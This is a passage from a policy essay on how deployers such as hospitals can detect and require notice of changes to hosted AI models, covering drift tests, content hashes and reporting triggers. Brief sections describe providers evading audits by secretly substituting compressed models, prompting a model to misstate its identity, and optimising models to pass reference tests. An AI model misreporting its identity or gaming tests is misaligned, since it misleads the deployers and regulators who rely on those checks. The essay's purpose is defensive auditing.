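| Flags changes relevant to safety in its changelog | 2 |
| Names the exact version that it evaluated for safety | 1 |
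| Lets an outsider confirm that the model being served is the one evaluated | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to a model version | 0 |

The figure in the fifth row is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall give it as four in a sentence and as three in the score beside it. Anyone quoting it should check the paper's accompanying dataset. Either way, most of the nine announce new models and prices more reliably than changes to models already in use.

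One person scored all the providers, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score, but did not rescore the providers. Another rater might well have judged some borderline cases differently. The zeros are probably the most reliable results, because the researchers tried to disprove each one by searching documentation and archived pages for a counterexample. A zero means that no public evidence exists, though the provider may still keep such records internally.

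The host scores are less informative, and a hospital choosing between hosts would learn little from them. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two. Groq scored three even though it automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer variants.

A broader survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025), also found weak disclosure. The average transparency score of the companies it assessed fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from the addition of new questions and new companies, including DeepSeek and xAI.

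### Linking a safety evaluation to a model

Even a deployer that pins a snapshot may not be able to find the safety results for it. Abraham and Bucknall illustrate this with GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in their sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Neither name is in the company's list of the names API customers can use for GPT-5, and the card does not match the results to a dated snapshot.

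Abraham and Bucknall correctly conclude that an auditor cannot determine which snapshot produced the results, but for one of the two models an auditor could make a good guess. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*, "gpt-5" in the API is the reasoning model, and its only listed snapshot has the same date as the system card. That snapshot is unlikely to be very different from the model OpenAI tested.

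The other model is harder to trace. OpenAI offered ChatGPT's non-reasoning model to developers as "gpt-5-chat-latest", and its *GPT-5 Chat* page lists that name as a snapshot, although it is plainly an alias. A customer using the alias could not know whether the published results still applied.

OpenAI faced a similar problem when it compared GPT-5 with its predecessors. It tested the latest versions of live models such as o3 and warned that their scores might differ slightly from those published at launch. In a contract, "the safety results for o3" could therefore mean either set of scores.

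Anthropic came closest to naming what it had tested. It ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it partial credit. For some dangerous abilities, though, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. That score is a cautious estimate of the worst case but a poor baseline for detecting later changes, because the released model may never have scored that high.

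### Content hashes

A *content hash* can identify a model precisely. It is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies model versions by content hash and keeps old versions available, so a researcher who notes the hash during a test can call the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider or host.

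They take this as evidence that other companies could do the same, and the evidence is convincing for files. A hash does not reveal a model's weights, so a provider could publish one without giving away anything valuable. A hospital with a copy of an open-weight model can calculate the hash itself, but it cannot do that for a closed model on someone else's computers, so it would still have to trust the host to run the version that the hash identifies.

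Replicate makes an exception for the models in its *Official models*, which customers can call without specifying a version and which Replicate keeps up to date. These are the company's most convenient models, with predictable prices and no wait for a model to start, but customers who choose them for that convenience give up the fixed version.

A hash of the weights alone would stay the same after a change to any of the layers around them, such as the system prompt. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but it reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the rules for choosing each word from the model's predictions). It says these updates occasionally cause "minor differences" in behaviour.

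The differences are sometimes significant. The bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 were in the systems that run the models, so a matching hash of the weights would have falsely reassured customers.

A better identifier would cover the whole service. Replicate's *Model versions* explains that bug fixes in the source code and updates to supporting software can change a model's behaviour, as retraining can, and that all of these appear as new versions. SemanticDiff reproduces a change note for Cog, Replicate's packaging tool, that describes printing hash-based references for a whole package and for its weights. A provider of a closed model could similarly issue a new identifier whenever it changed any layer that affects answers. Customers would see many new identifiers, most of them for changes that made no difference to their work, because a hash does not show whether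 the provider corrected a typo or retrained the model. They would need a specification to tell such changes apart.

### Behaviour rules as a specification

Some providers publish rules for how their models should behave. One of OpenAI's rules, the *instruction hierarchy* described in the GPT-5 system card, is that a model should put OpenAI's instructions ahead of those of the company that built the product, and that company's instructions ahead of the user's.

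The hospital could make some use of this. Suppose it instructs the model to flag every message that mentions chest pain, and a patient writes, "I have chest pain, but please don't mark this as urgent." If the model obeyed the patient, the hospital could cite a written rule that the model had broken, which is fairly close to a deviation in nuclear defect reporting.

The rule does not help with the 25 messages that the tool already misses, because it does not specify how many urgent messages a model should recognise. It is also only an aim. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported that gpt-5-main had become worse at following the hierarchy and promised a fix. If each breach counted as a deviation, OpenAI would have had deviations to report on the day of release.

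A provider can also rewrite its rules, much as Ansys could remove a deviation by changing its user's manual. Any contract that relies on published rules should therefore attach a dated copy.

### System card results as a specification

System cards report numerical scores, which makes them easier to compare. The provider can run the same tests on every new snapshot, and the results are the same for all customers. If a new version scored much worse than the published score, the provider could hardly deny that something had changed.

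Some differences between models are too small to warrant a notice. On one set of attempts to trick a model into helping with crime, gpt-5-main gave a safe answer 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.7%. OpenAI attributed several slightly larger declines on other tests to natural noise but accepted that others were real. A specification based on these scores would have to state how far each may fall before the provider must treat the fall as a departure.

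A usable baseline needs a fixed test set and a fixed grader as well as a fixed model, because the tests change too. OpenAI planned to stop publishing one of its older test sets because its models were getting nearly perfect scores on it. It also uses other language models to grade answers. In its test of factual accuracy, human reviewers agreed with the grader 75% of the time, so replacing the grader could change the score even if the model stayed the same. Providers also make reporting errors, and xAI has had to correct one.

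The bigger weakness is that the tests in a system card were not designed around the hospital's work. A model could match every published score and still flag fewer urgent messages. System card results can support a general warning to all customers, but not a finding that this hospital's tool has become unsafe.

### The hospital's own test

The hospital's acceptance test measures what the hospital cares about. It resembles dedication, in which a nuclear plant identifies a catalogue part's critical characteristics, verifies them and then designates the part for safety use. For the hospital, the critical characteristic is the share of urgent messages that the tool flags, and the hospital accepted a result of 95%.

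The hospital has fewer ways to check than a plant does, because it cannot visit the factory and can only send in messages and read the answers. If its test set contained few long messages, the 95% figure could hide the weakness that Larkfield's provider found.

Dedication also moves the legal duty to the organisation that dedicates the part. According to eCFR, that organisation is responsible for identifying and evaluating deviations and reporting defects. If an AI law treated an acceptance test the same way, the hospital would have to discover and report a fall from 95% to 90%, even if the provider had caused it by moving the alias.

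A provider also cannot be responsible for thousands of private tests it has never seen, many of them based on confidential records. A large customer might persuade its provider to run an agreed test, perhaps with invented patient messages, before each new snapshot goes live, but a small one like Larkfield probably couldn't.

Holding the provider to its own published results and rules, which it knows and can test, seems most workable. The hospital could then use its acceptance test as evidence when it reports a problem. The provider would have to investigate a documented fall from 95% to 90%, but would not be in breach just because one customer's score had dropped.

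### Permission to test

The hospital also needs permission to run its test and share the results. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that could deter outside benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader restrictions on competing products, which a company might apply to benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

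The broader clauses are unlikely to stop a hospital from checking its own tool, because the hospital is not building a rival model. They are a greater worry for an outside laboratory that works with AI companies, or for a deployer that wants to publish a comparison of several models. A competing-product clause has been enforced at least once, in July 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to press reports at the time, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

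Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for disclosing changes and also recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest the safe harbour could require non-commercial intent. That condition might exclude Larkfield, which sells its tool, although Larkfield's test results could be as useful to other deployers as a university's.

### What the hospital should write down

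For the 95% to serve as a baseline, the hospital's contract and test records need to fix everything that produced it:

- the snapshot, the company serving it and the date of the test;
- the hospital's own instructions to the model and its settings;
- the test messages, the doctors' markings and the method of scoring;
- dated copies of the provider's behaviour rules and system card;
- the hospital's right to repeat the test and share the results with the provider, other customers and regulators.

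Settings that make a model's answers less random help the hospital repeat its test, but they do not keep the snapshot from changing. If the hospital must keep using an alias, it can save the model identifier that some APIs return with each answer. The hospital has to take the provider's word for the identifier, since no outsider can confirm it. But if the identifier changes on a Tuesday and the nurses begin finding more missed messages on Wednesday, the hospital can ask the provider what changed on Tuesday.

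## Detecting changes the provider has not announced

The hospital group can check for unannounced changes to the model by sending it the same messages at different times and comparing the answers. Because the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, it has to work out whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy when asked whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%.

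The fall in GPT-4's coding score came from a change in format. The June version wrapped its code in the marks that chat windows use to display code, although the prompt had asked for code only. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March, so GPT-4 had become better at these problems, though worse at following the instruction.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), criticised an early version of the study for not checking whether the code was correct. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour on a particular prompt, and found no evidence that capability had declined. They also noticed that every number in the prime test was prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

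The 84.0% figure comes from a later version of the study with 500 numbers of each kind. The larger sample addresses part of this objection but perhaps not all of it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors, which are the easiest to spot. Zou conceded in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

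Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change of format can still break a product. If the hospital's software looks for the single word "urgent" and a new snapshot starts writing full sentences, the tool could miss messages that the model has ranked correctly. The hospital should test the whole tool and save the model's raw answers so that it can tell a formatting problem from a medical one.

The study also measured how much answers vary between runs of the same version, which many later reports of drift leave out. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, while two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes and made new ones.

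OpenAI had released both versions under separate dated names, so these were not silent updates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that looks more like one. It compares ChatGPT-5's responses to vulnerable users in October 2025 with benchmark results obtained through the same API name in August. The August answers contained roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the balance had reversed. GPT-4o barely changed in the same comparison, which makes a difference in test set-up a less likely explanation. However, the comparison used only 14 prompts, and another AI model graded the answers.

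### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. The tester collects one set of answers from a reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same API a month earlier, and another set from the service today. The tester then checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

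Their statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), compares the similarity of answers within each set to the similarity between the sets:

MMD = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The test scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If the model has not changed, answers from different sets are about as alike as answers from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero. The tester can then pool the two sets, split the pool at random many times and recalculate the MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD as large as that of the original sets, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

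In simulations, Gao and colleagues used the test to detect watermarking and the storage of weights at lower precision. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers per set, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it typically detected a real change about three times in four. It was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision.

They then tested 31 *endpoints* (a model as served by one company) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. The most expensive audit cost $0.93. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and its code is public for anyone who wants to repeat the work.

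A large MMD does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a coding test, the MMD between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

### Providers that hide a substitution

A dishonest provider could try to evade such a test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, usually a compressed copy of its advertised model. When the compressed copy answered only 20% of requests, the MMD test did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when the compressed copy answered every request, so the 77.4% power reported in the earlier study is not a reliable guide.

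Other methods based on text also did badly:

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing could not tell the compressed copy from the original. Their accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.
- Asking the model what it was sometimes revealed its family, but not reliably its size or precision. A system prompt could also instruct it to give a false name.
- Benchmark scores barely moved. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a test of general knowledge, and its compressed copy scored 77.84%.

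The benchmark result is partly reassuring, since a customer who only needs general knowledge has lost very little. But a provider could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model. The hospital's private messages are harder to recognise, at least until the hospital has sent the same set several times.

Cai and colleagues compared the outputs of several services with those of their own copies of two models, using settings that should make each model pick its most likely answer. Over 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly. Differences in hardware and software probably explain this, so a customer cannot treat every mismatch as evidence that the provider has swapped models. Cai and colleagues did not accuse any live service of substitution or give a cost per audit.

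They consider special hardware the most robust solution. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. In their trial, it reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%. However, the provider has to install it, and the customer has to trust the chip maker.

### Watching a single token

A model picks each token from a list of probabilities, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These log-probabilities can shift even when the visible answer stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The test averages each token's log-probability over ten requests before a possible change and ten after, then calculates the average absolute difference between the two sets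 of averages. It uses random shuffling to judge whether that difference is larger than chance would produce.

They tried this on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small open models. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC | Cost of sampling every hour for a year |
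|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

Power depends on how many false alarms the tester will accept, so it is not the same as the AUC. Still, the method could detect a single step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of competing methods.

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live endpoints from ten providers. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. In one case, at a host called Chutes, the probabilities had stayed the same, so the change was probably a superficial one to the tokenizer. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share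 details.

The method needs log-probabilities, which a provider can withhold. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. The method could also miss a change that shortens a model's answers without affecting the first token.

In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected changes using only the text of the answer. They searched for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely choice. With randomness at its lowest setting, an unchanged model keeps alternating between the two, but a tiny change in the weights can make it always choose the same one. Five such prompts, sent three times each, gave an AUC of 0.9, and hourly testing cost about $2.20 a year. For nearly a quarter of the 131 endpoints they searched, they could not find such prompts cheaply.

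Over 23 days of testing, eight of 53 live endpoints showed lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. A customer running the test would have detected the change but would have needed the changelog to learn which model was now answering.

### How many messages the hospital needs

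These detectors do not measure whether the hospital's tool misses urgent messages more often. To measure that, the hospital needs messages that its doctors have already labelled.

Suppose a new snapshot flags 92% of urgent messages instead of 95%. The tool would then miss 40 a day instead of 25. The hospital could test one sample of urgent messages before the change and a separate sample afterwards. The number of messages it needs in each sample is approximately:

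n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95 and p₂ is 0.92. The 1.960 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 to 80% power. This gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,060

The hospital would need about 1,060 urgent messages in each sample, or 2,120 in all. Doctors would also have to read many messages that the tool did not flag, to find the urgent ones it missed. If the second sample fell in flu season, the messages might be harder to classify, which would look like a change in the model.

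A *paired* test avoids that problem by running the same messages through both versions. Only messages that one version flags and the other misses help show which is better, and McNemar's test checks whether these disagreements favor one version more than chance would explain. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its sample-size calculation for comparing models on the same kind of pairing.

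If D is the share of messages on which the versions disagree and d is the fall of 0.03, the hospital needs approximately:

n = [1.960 × √D + 0.842 × √(D − d²)]² / d²

| Newly missed | Newly caught | Disagreement (D) | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 260 |
| 4% | 1% | 5% | 430 |
| 7.6% | 4.6% | 12.2% | 1,060 |

In the last row, the two versions' errors are independent, so pairing does not reduce the number of messages needed to test each version. It still halves the labelling, because both versions use the same messages. Two snapshots of one model probably fail on many of the same messages, so the middle row is a more plausible guess. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the "exact conditional" version of the test needs noticeably more pairs than the ordinary one.

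*RADE* (2026) recommends tracking the share of requests whose outcome changes after an update, and treats those requests as a list to inspect rather than as failures. If the outcome changed for 5% of 430 messages, a doctor would have about 22 to read.

The hospital has to save the old version's answers, since the provider may withdraw that snapshot. It should also run the test set twice on an unchanged model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and uses it to measure how much apparent drift is noise. If random variation raised the disagreement from 5% to 7%, the hospital would need about 610 messages instead of 430.

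### Eighteen false alarms a year

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small trial in which a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the provider's infrastructure as the cause, which is possible, but one different answer could just as easily be ordinary variation in the model's output.

Testing an unchanged model every day at the 5% significance level will produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). The hospital's staff would probably learn to ignore the alarms.

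The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. The hospital would raise an alarm only if the result had a probability below 0.05 / 365, or about 0.00014, on an unchanged model. The chance of any false alarm in the year would then be at most 5%, even if the daily tests reuse the same messages.

At the stricter level, the 1.960 in the formulas becomes about 3.81, so the paired test with 5% disagreement needs about 1,200 messages instead of 430, and the unpaired test needs about 2,920 in each sample. A weekly test with the same yearly risk of a false alarm would need about 950 pairs. But a fall to 92% could then go unnoticed for a week, during which the tool would miss about 105 more urgent messages than before.

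It is cheaper to run one of the one-token detectors every hour and the full medical test only when the detector raises an alarm. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking for the hourly check. Their monitoring amounted to roughly 375,000 hourly tests, which would have produced almost 19,000 false alarms at the 5% level, so they reported a change only when the statistic was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

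A slow decline could stay below such a threshold. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying a CUSUM chart, a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations over time. A run of slightly bad days could then alert the hospital even if no single day did.

### What an alarm proves, and when notice is still needed

If the hospital's corrected test raises an alarm, the hospital has good evidence that its tool now handles these messages differently, but it does not know whether the provider retrained the model, the host changed a routing rule, or the hospital's own software started cutting messages short. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they studied discloses in its API responses which route a request took.

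A regulator therefore could not treat the alarm as proof that the provider had broken a duty to announce changes, but could cite it as a reason to demand the provider's records for the week of the alarm. Statistical significance also does not establish that a change is dangerous. A fall from 95.0% to 94.9% would be significant with enough messages, and a fall to 90% might not be if there were too few.

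A test that finds no change is even weaker evidence. At 80% power, the hospital would miss a fall to 92% one time in five. It could also be testing under the wrong conditions. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, and its answers looked as sound as those of a model trained on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the step-by-step reasoning, the answers got worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data rose. A hospital that tested with reasoning on could pass a model that became unsafe when someone shortened the reasoning to save money.

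Notice from the provider helps most when a change affects the model only under rare conditions. Suppose 1% of urgent messages contain a long list of prescriptions, and a new snapshot flags only half of those instead of 95%. The overall share of urgent messages flagged falls from 95% to 94.55%. By the unpaired formula, the hospital would need about 38,000 messages in each sample to detect this drop. If the provider named the condition, the hospital could test only messages with long prescription lists. About a dozen in each sample would then be enough by the same formula, though a careful tester would use a few dozen.

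If the model had missed those symptoms since its release, as Larkfield's did, a test for changes would never detect the problem. A provider can also give notice before an update goes live, whereas every method described here works only once the new version is responding to queries.

A provider cannot announce a change it doesn't know it has made. A customer with saved answers and a labelled test set might have noticed the Claude bugs of August 2025 before Anthropic identified them.

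## Deciding which changes and failures must be reported

Part 21 requires a report when a deviation could create a substantial safety hazard, which the NRC defines as a loss of safety function that greatly reduces the protection of public health and safety. Engineers can apply this test to a relay once they know what it controls, but the developer of a general-purpose model rarely knows what a given customer relies on the model to do.

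A literal AI version of the nuclear rule might require a provider to report any failure or change that could weaken a safety function so badly that people lose much of their protection from serious harm. Every part of that requirement would have to be defined in more detail before a provider could comply with it.

### Translating "substantial safety hazard"

A nuclear part has a safety function because engineers designed it into the plant. The hospital group's model has one only because the hospital uses it to set the order in which nurses read messages. The same snapshot has no safety function at a bank that uses it to summarise meetings.

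Providers build some safeguards into the model. They may train it to refuse to help with weapons, to follow the deployer's instructions over the user's, and to stay within its permissions. A provider can judge a failure of these safeguards without knowing how a deployer, such as a hospital, uses the model. Any other safety function exists only in a deployer's product, where the provider can't see it.

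"Major reduction" is awkward to apply to a model because its failures are measured as rates. If a new snapshot flags 92% of the hospital's urgent messages instead of 95%, it catches about 3% fewer, which sounds minor, but misses 60% more (40 a day instead of 25). The number of missed messages is the better measure, because patients wait longer when their messages are missed.

A rule based only on the relative rise would include trivial cases, though. If a failure went from one in 10,000 urgent messages to two, the rate would double, but the hospital would still see only one every ten days instead of one every twenty. The definition therefore also needs a minimum number of people affected, counted across all deployers. If 200 hospitals of this size used the new snapshot, together they would miss 3,000 more urgent messages a day, but each hospital would see only its own 15.

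The nuclear rule covers defects that "could" create a danger, so it requires a report before an accident happens. Plants under-reported when they read "could" as "did". Applied to a general-purpose model, the same word would cover almost every failure, because thousands of products are built on the model and any given failure could probably become dangerous in at least one of them.

One way to narrow it is to consider only the uses a provider should expect. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take a similar approach, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the newsletter datalawgy. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service doesn't change this if the provider's own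 examples promote that use. The guidelines cover which systems are high-risk, not who must report faults, but the same reasoning applies well to reporting. A provider that advertises its model to hospitals should have to consider how a failure would affect patients.

Every model also has weaknesses that its provider knows about at release. If each one required a notice, deployers would receive many notices with every new snapshot. It would be more sensible to let the provider list known weaknesses at release, and to require a notice only when it finds a new one or learns that a listed one is clearly worse than stated. Providers would then be tempted to write vague entries such as "May make mistakes with medical text", which would cover nearly any failure the hospital could meet. An entry should therefore count only if it names the conditions in which the failure occurs and gives a measured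 failure rate.

### Thresholds for capability and drift

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A **capability trigger** applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked. The provider would have to evaluate the model again in full.
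- A **drift trigger** applies when the answers to a large set of fixed prompts shift past a calibrated threshold, or when the model becomes less reliable at producing a required format. The provider would have to update its documentation.
- A **component trigger** applies when the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, router, tool permission, computing budget or tokenizer. The provider would have to log the change within a fixed period, whatever its effect.

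The capability trigger would probably miss the hospital's fall to 92% because general benchmarks do not measure it. The drift trigger might detect that something had shifted, but not that patients were worse off. The component trigger would catch a routing change even if nobody had measured its effect.

A change in numerical precision might not meet any of these triggers. Abraham and Bucknall class it as a change to the model and leave it out of their list of components. It is also unlikely to meet the capability trigger, because Cai and colleagues found that a compressed model can score almost the same as the original on a benchmark. The drift trigger could still apply, but Abraham and Bucknall do not try to settle how sensitive it should be.

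Abraham and Bucknall also concede that providers may optimise for the reference tests while the model changes in ways the tests don't cover. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who has to keep a score above a threshold will fix the failures that lower it and may not notice what got worse outside the test. They suggest rotating the tests or giving private tests to qualified outsiders, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. If the tests rotate, the provider has to run both the old and the new snapshot on each new set, or the scores won't be comparable.

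A provider can also stay under a threshold if performance falls gradually over several updates. Suppose the rule requires notice of a two-point fall, and three successive updates take the hospital's rate from 95% to 94%, 93% and 92%. No single update requires notice, but the hospital ends up missing 40 messages a day. The rule should require providers to compare each update with the last version for which customers received a notice.

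All three triggers require a change, so none would apply to the problem with long messages that Larkfield's model has had since its release.

### Effects on outcomes, reasoning and groups of people

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a different test for US government agencies that use AI to make decisions, such as whether to approve a disability claim. An update would count as a "material model change" if it significantly affected outcomes, the reasoning behind them or the people they concern. The agency would then have to update its file on the system, give notice and explain the expected impact. Moving to a different model architecture might warrant more scrutiny than retraining the existing model.

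Checking each group separately is the most useful part, because an average can hide a serious decline. A new snapshot could raise the hospital's overall rate from 95% to 96% while lowering the rate for patients over 80 from 95% to 85%, and a capability trigger would count this as an improvement.

The reasoning test covers changes that don't affect the totals. If a model used to rely on a claimant's work history and now relies on medical evidence, it may approve the same share of claims, but claimants need to submit different documents. Caputo suggests detecting this by running the same cases through the old and new versions and comparing the activity inside the network. A hospital that rents a closed model cannot do this, and even the provider would struggle to tell which internal differences matter.

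Caputo places the duty on the agency, which is in the hospital's position. An agency that buys its model from a vendor can't assess an update it doesn't know about, so the test works only if the vendor notifies the agency first.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

The EU's test for a "substantial modification" applies to high-risk AI systems already on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change can qualify only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the AI Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or, as CERRE explains, alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which is far more work than sending a notice, so the threshold has to be higher than a notice duty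 would need.

The exemption for planned changes causes the most trouble. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. System A rates each patient's risk before surgery, and System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards. To reduce false alarms for nurses, System C uses looser alarm limits for patients whom System A rated low-risk. The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data to make it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But a given rating now corresponds to a slightly different level of risk, so System C may get worse at detecting patients in trouble even though it hasn't changed.

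CERRE also considers a vendor of recruitment software that swaps in a newer general-purpose model, significantly affecting accuracy. Whether the swap counts depends partly on what the vendor wrote in its original assessment. The vendor therefore has a reason to describe future changes broadly at the start, much as a model provider would have a reason to list its weaknesses vaguely.

General-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment, so the test has no baseline for them. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for modified general-purpose models, based on computing power. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and leaves out many changes to the layers around the model.

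The Commission must also write guidelines on substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, and the AI Office was still working on them in June 2026. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list which changes count as substantial and which do not, as the EU's guidance on medical device software does. Rules requiring providers to notify deployers could include similar lists.

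### A list of changes that always need notice

A list would spare providers from having to measure a change before deciding whether to mention it. This one has three levels:

| Notice to each affected deployer | Public log entry, unless tests show an effect worth a notice | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing an alias at a new snapshot | Lower numerical precision | More servers of the same kind |
| A new or stricter classifier that can block answers | Edits to the provider's system prompt | Changes to billing |
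| Sending requests to a different model, even in a trial | Updates to the retrieval system | Security repairs that cannot affect answers |
| A smaller default computing budget | A new tokenizer | |

The entry about trials matters because providers test new versions by randomly sending some users' requests to them, as CERRE describes. If the hospital's requests were included, its tool could behave differently for a week and then go back to normal, and its staff would struggle to work out why.

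The middle column is a compromise. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to keep answers short would have needed only a log entry at first, because only later tests revealed its harm. A log would at least have given customers a date to compare with their own results. A log also helps when small changes add up to a large one, as OpenAI suspected they had with GPT-4o.

A list of reportable changes will go out of date as providers add new layers, and it misses changes that a provider makes by accident, such as the bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. It also doesn't cover failures that were there from the start. The duty therefore needs a separate rule that a provider must send a notice when it finds or confirms a repeatable failure that it has not already described, if a deployer might rely on the model not to fail in that way.

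### Letting the deployer judge the hazard

An AI provider would usually be like a nuclear supplier that can't evaluate a deviation and must tell its purchasers about it under section 21.21(b). The provider knows how the model fails, but only the hospital knows how long an unflagged message waits and whether anyone else looks at it first.

A provider that found a repeatable failure would have to give deployers the facts unless it established that the failure is harmless in every use it advertises, permits or knows about, and kept its reasoning on file. Not knowing how customers use the model would never be grounds for finding a failure harmless.

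This makes the provider's decision much easier, because it only has to predict whether a deployer would have reason to check, not whether a patient would be hurt. After receiving the notice, the hospital can run its labelled messages through the old and new snapshots and count how many more the new one misses. It might then stay on the old snapshot or have a nurse skim the unflagged messages every hour. Another hospital, where nurses already read every message within the hour, might accept the new snapshot.

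One objection is that this gives the work to the organisations with the least access to the model. Deployers can't inspect the weights, the training data or other customers' complaints. If 200 deployers each work on a notice for two days, they will take 400 working days over a question that the provider might have narrowed down in a week. Some, like Larkfield, have hardly anyone who could do this work. If something goes wrong, the provider can still cite the notice in its defence.

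Much of this is right, and it is a reason to limit the work a provider can hand to deployers. The provider should do any work that would be the same for every deployer, including reproducing the failure, finding the conditions that cause it, measuring how often it happens and checking which snapshots have it. The deployer should have to do only the last step, which needs facts about its own product. Bentley accepted a similar division for its engineering software.

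More access to the model would not help with that step. In CERRE's hospital example, even the engineers who built System A could not predict the effect on System C unless someone told them that the two were connected, which the hospital's own staff know.

The objection still holds for the smallest deployers, which can do little with a notice unless it includes a workaround.

### Too many notices or too few

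Ansys warned that reporting too many errors could hide the important ones, and nuclear plant operators have made the same complaint about event reports. In 1992, one operator told the NRC that a lower reporting threshold would make significant events harder to notice among those that had no effect on safety.

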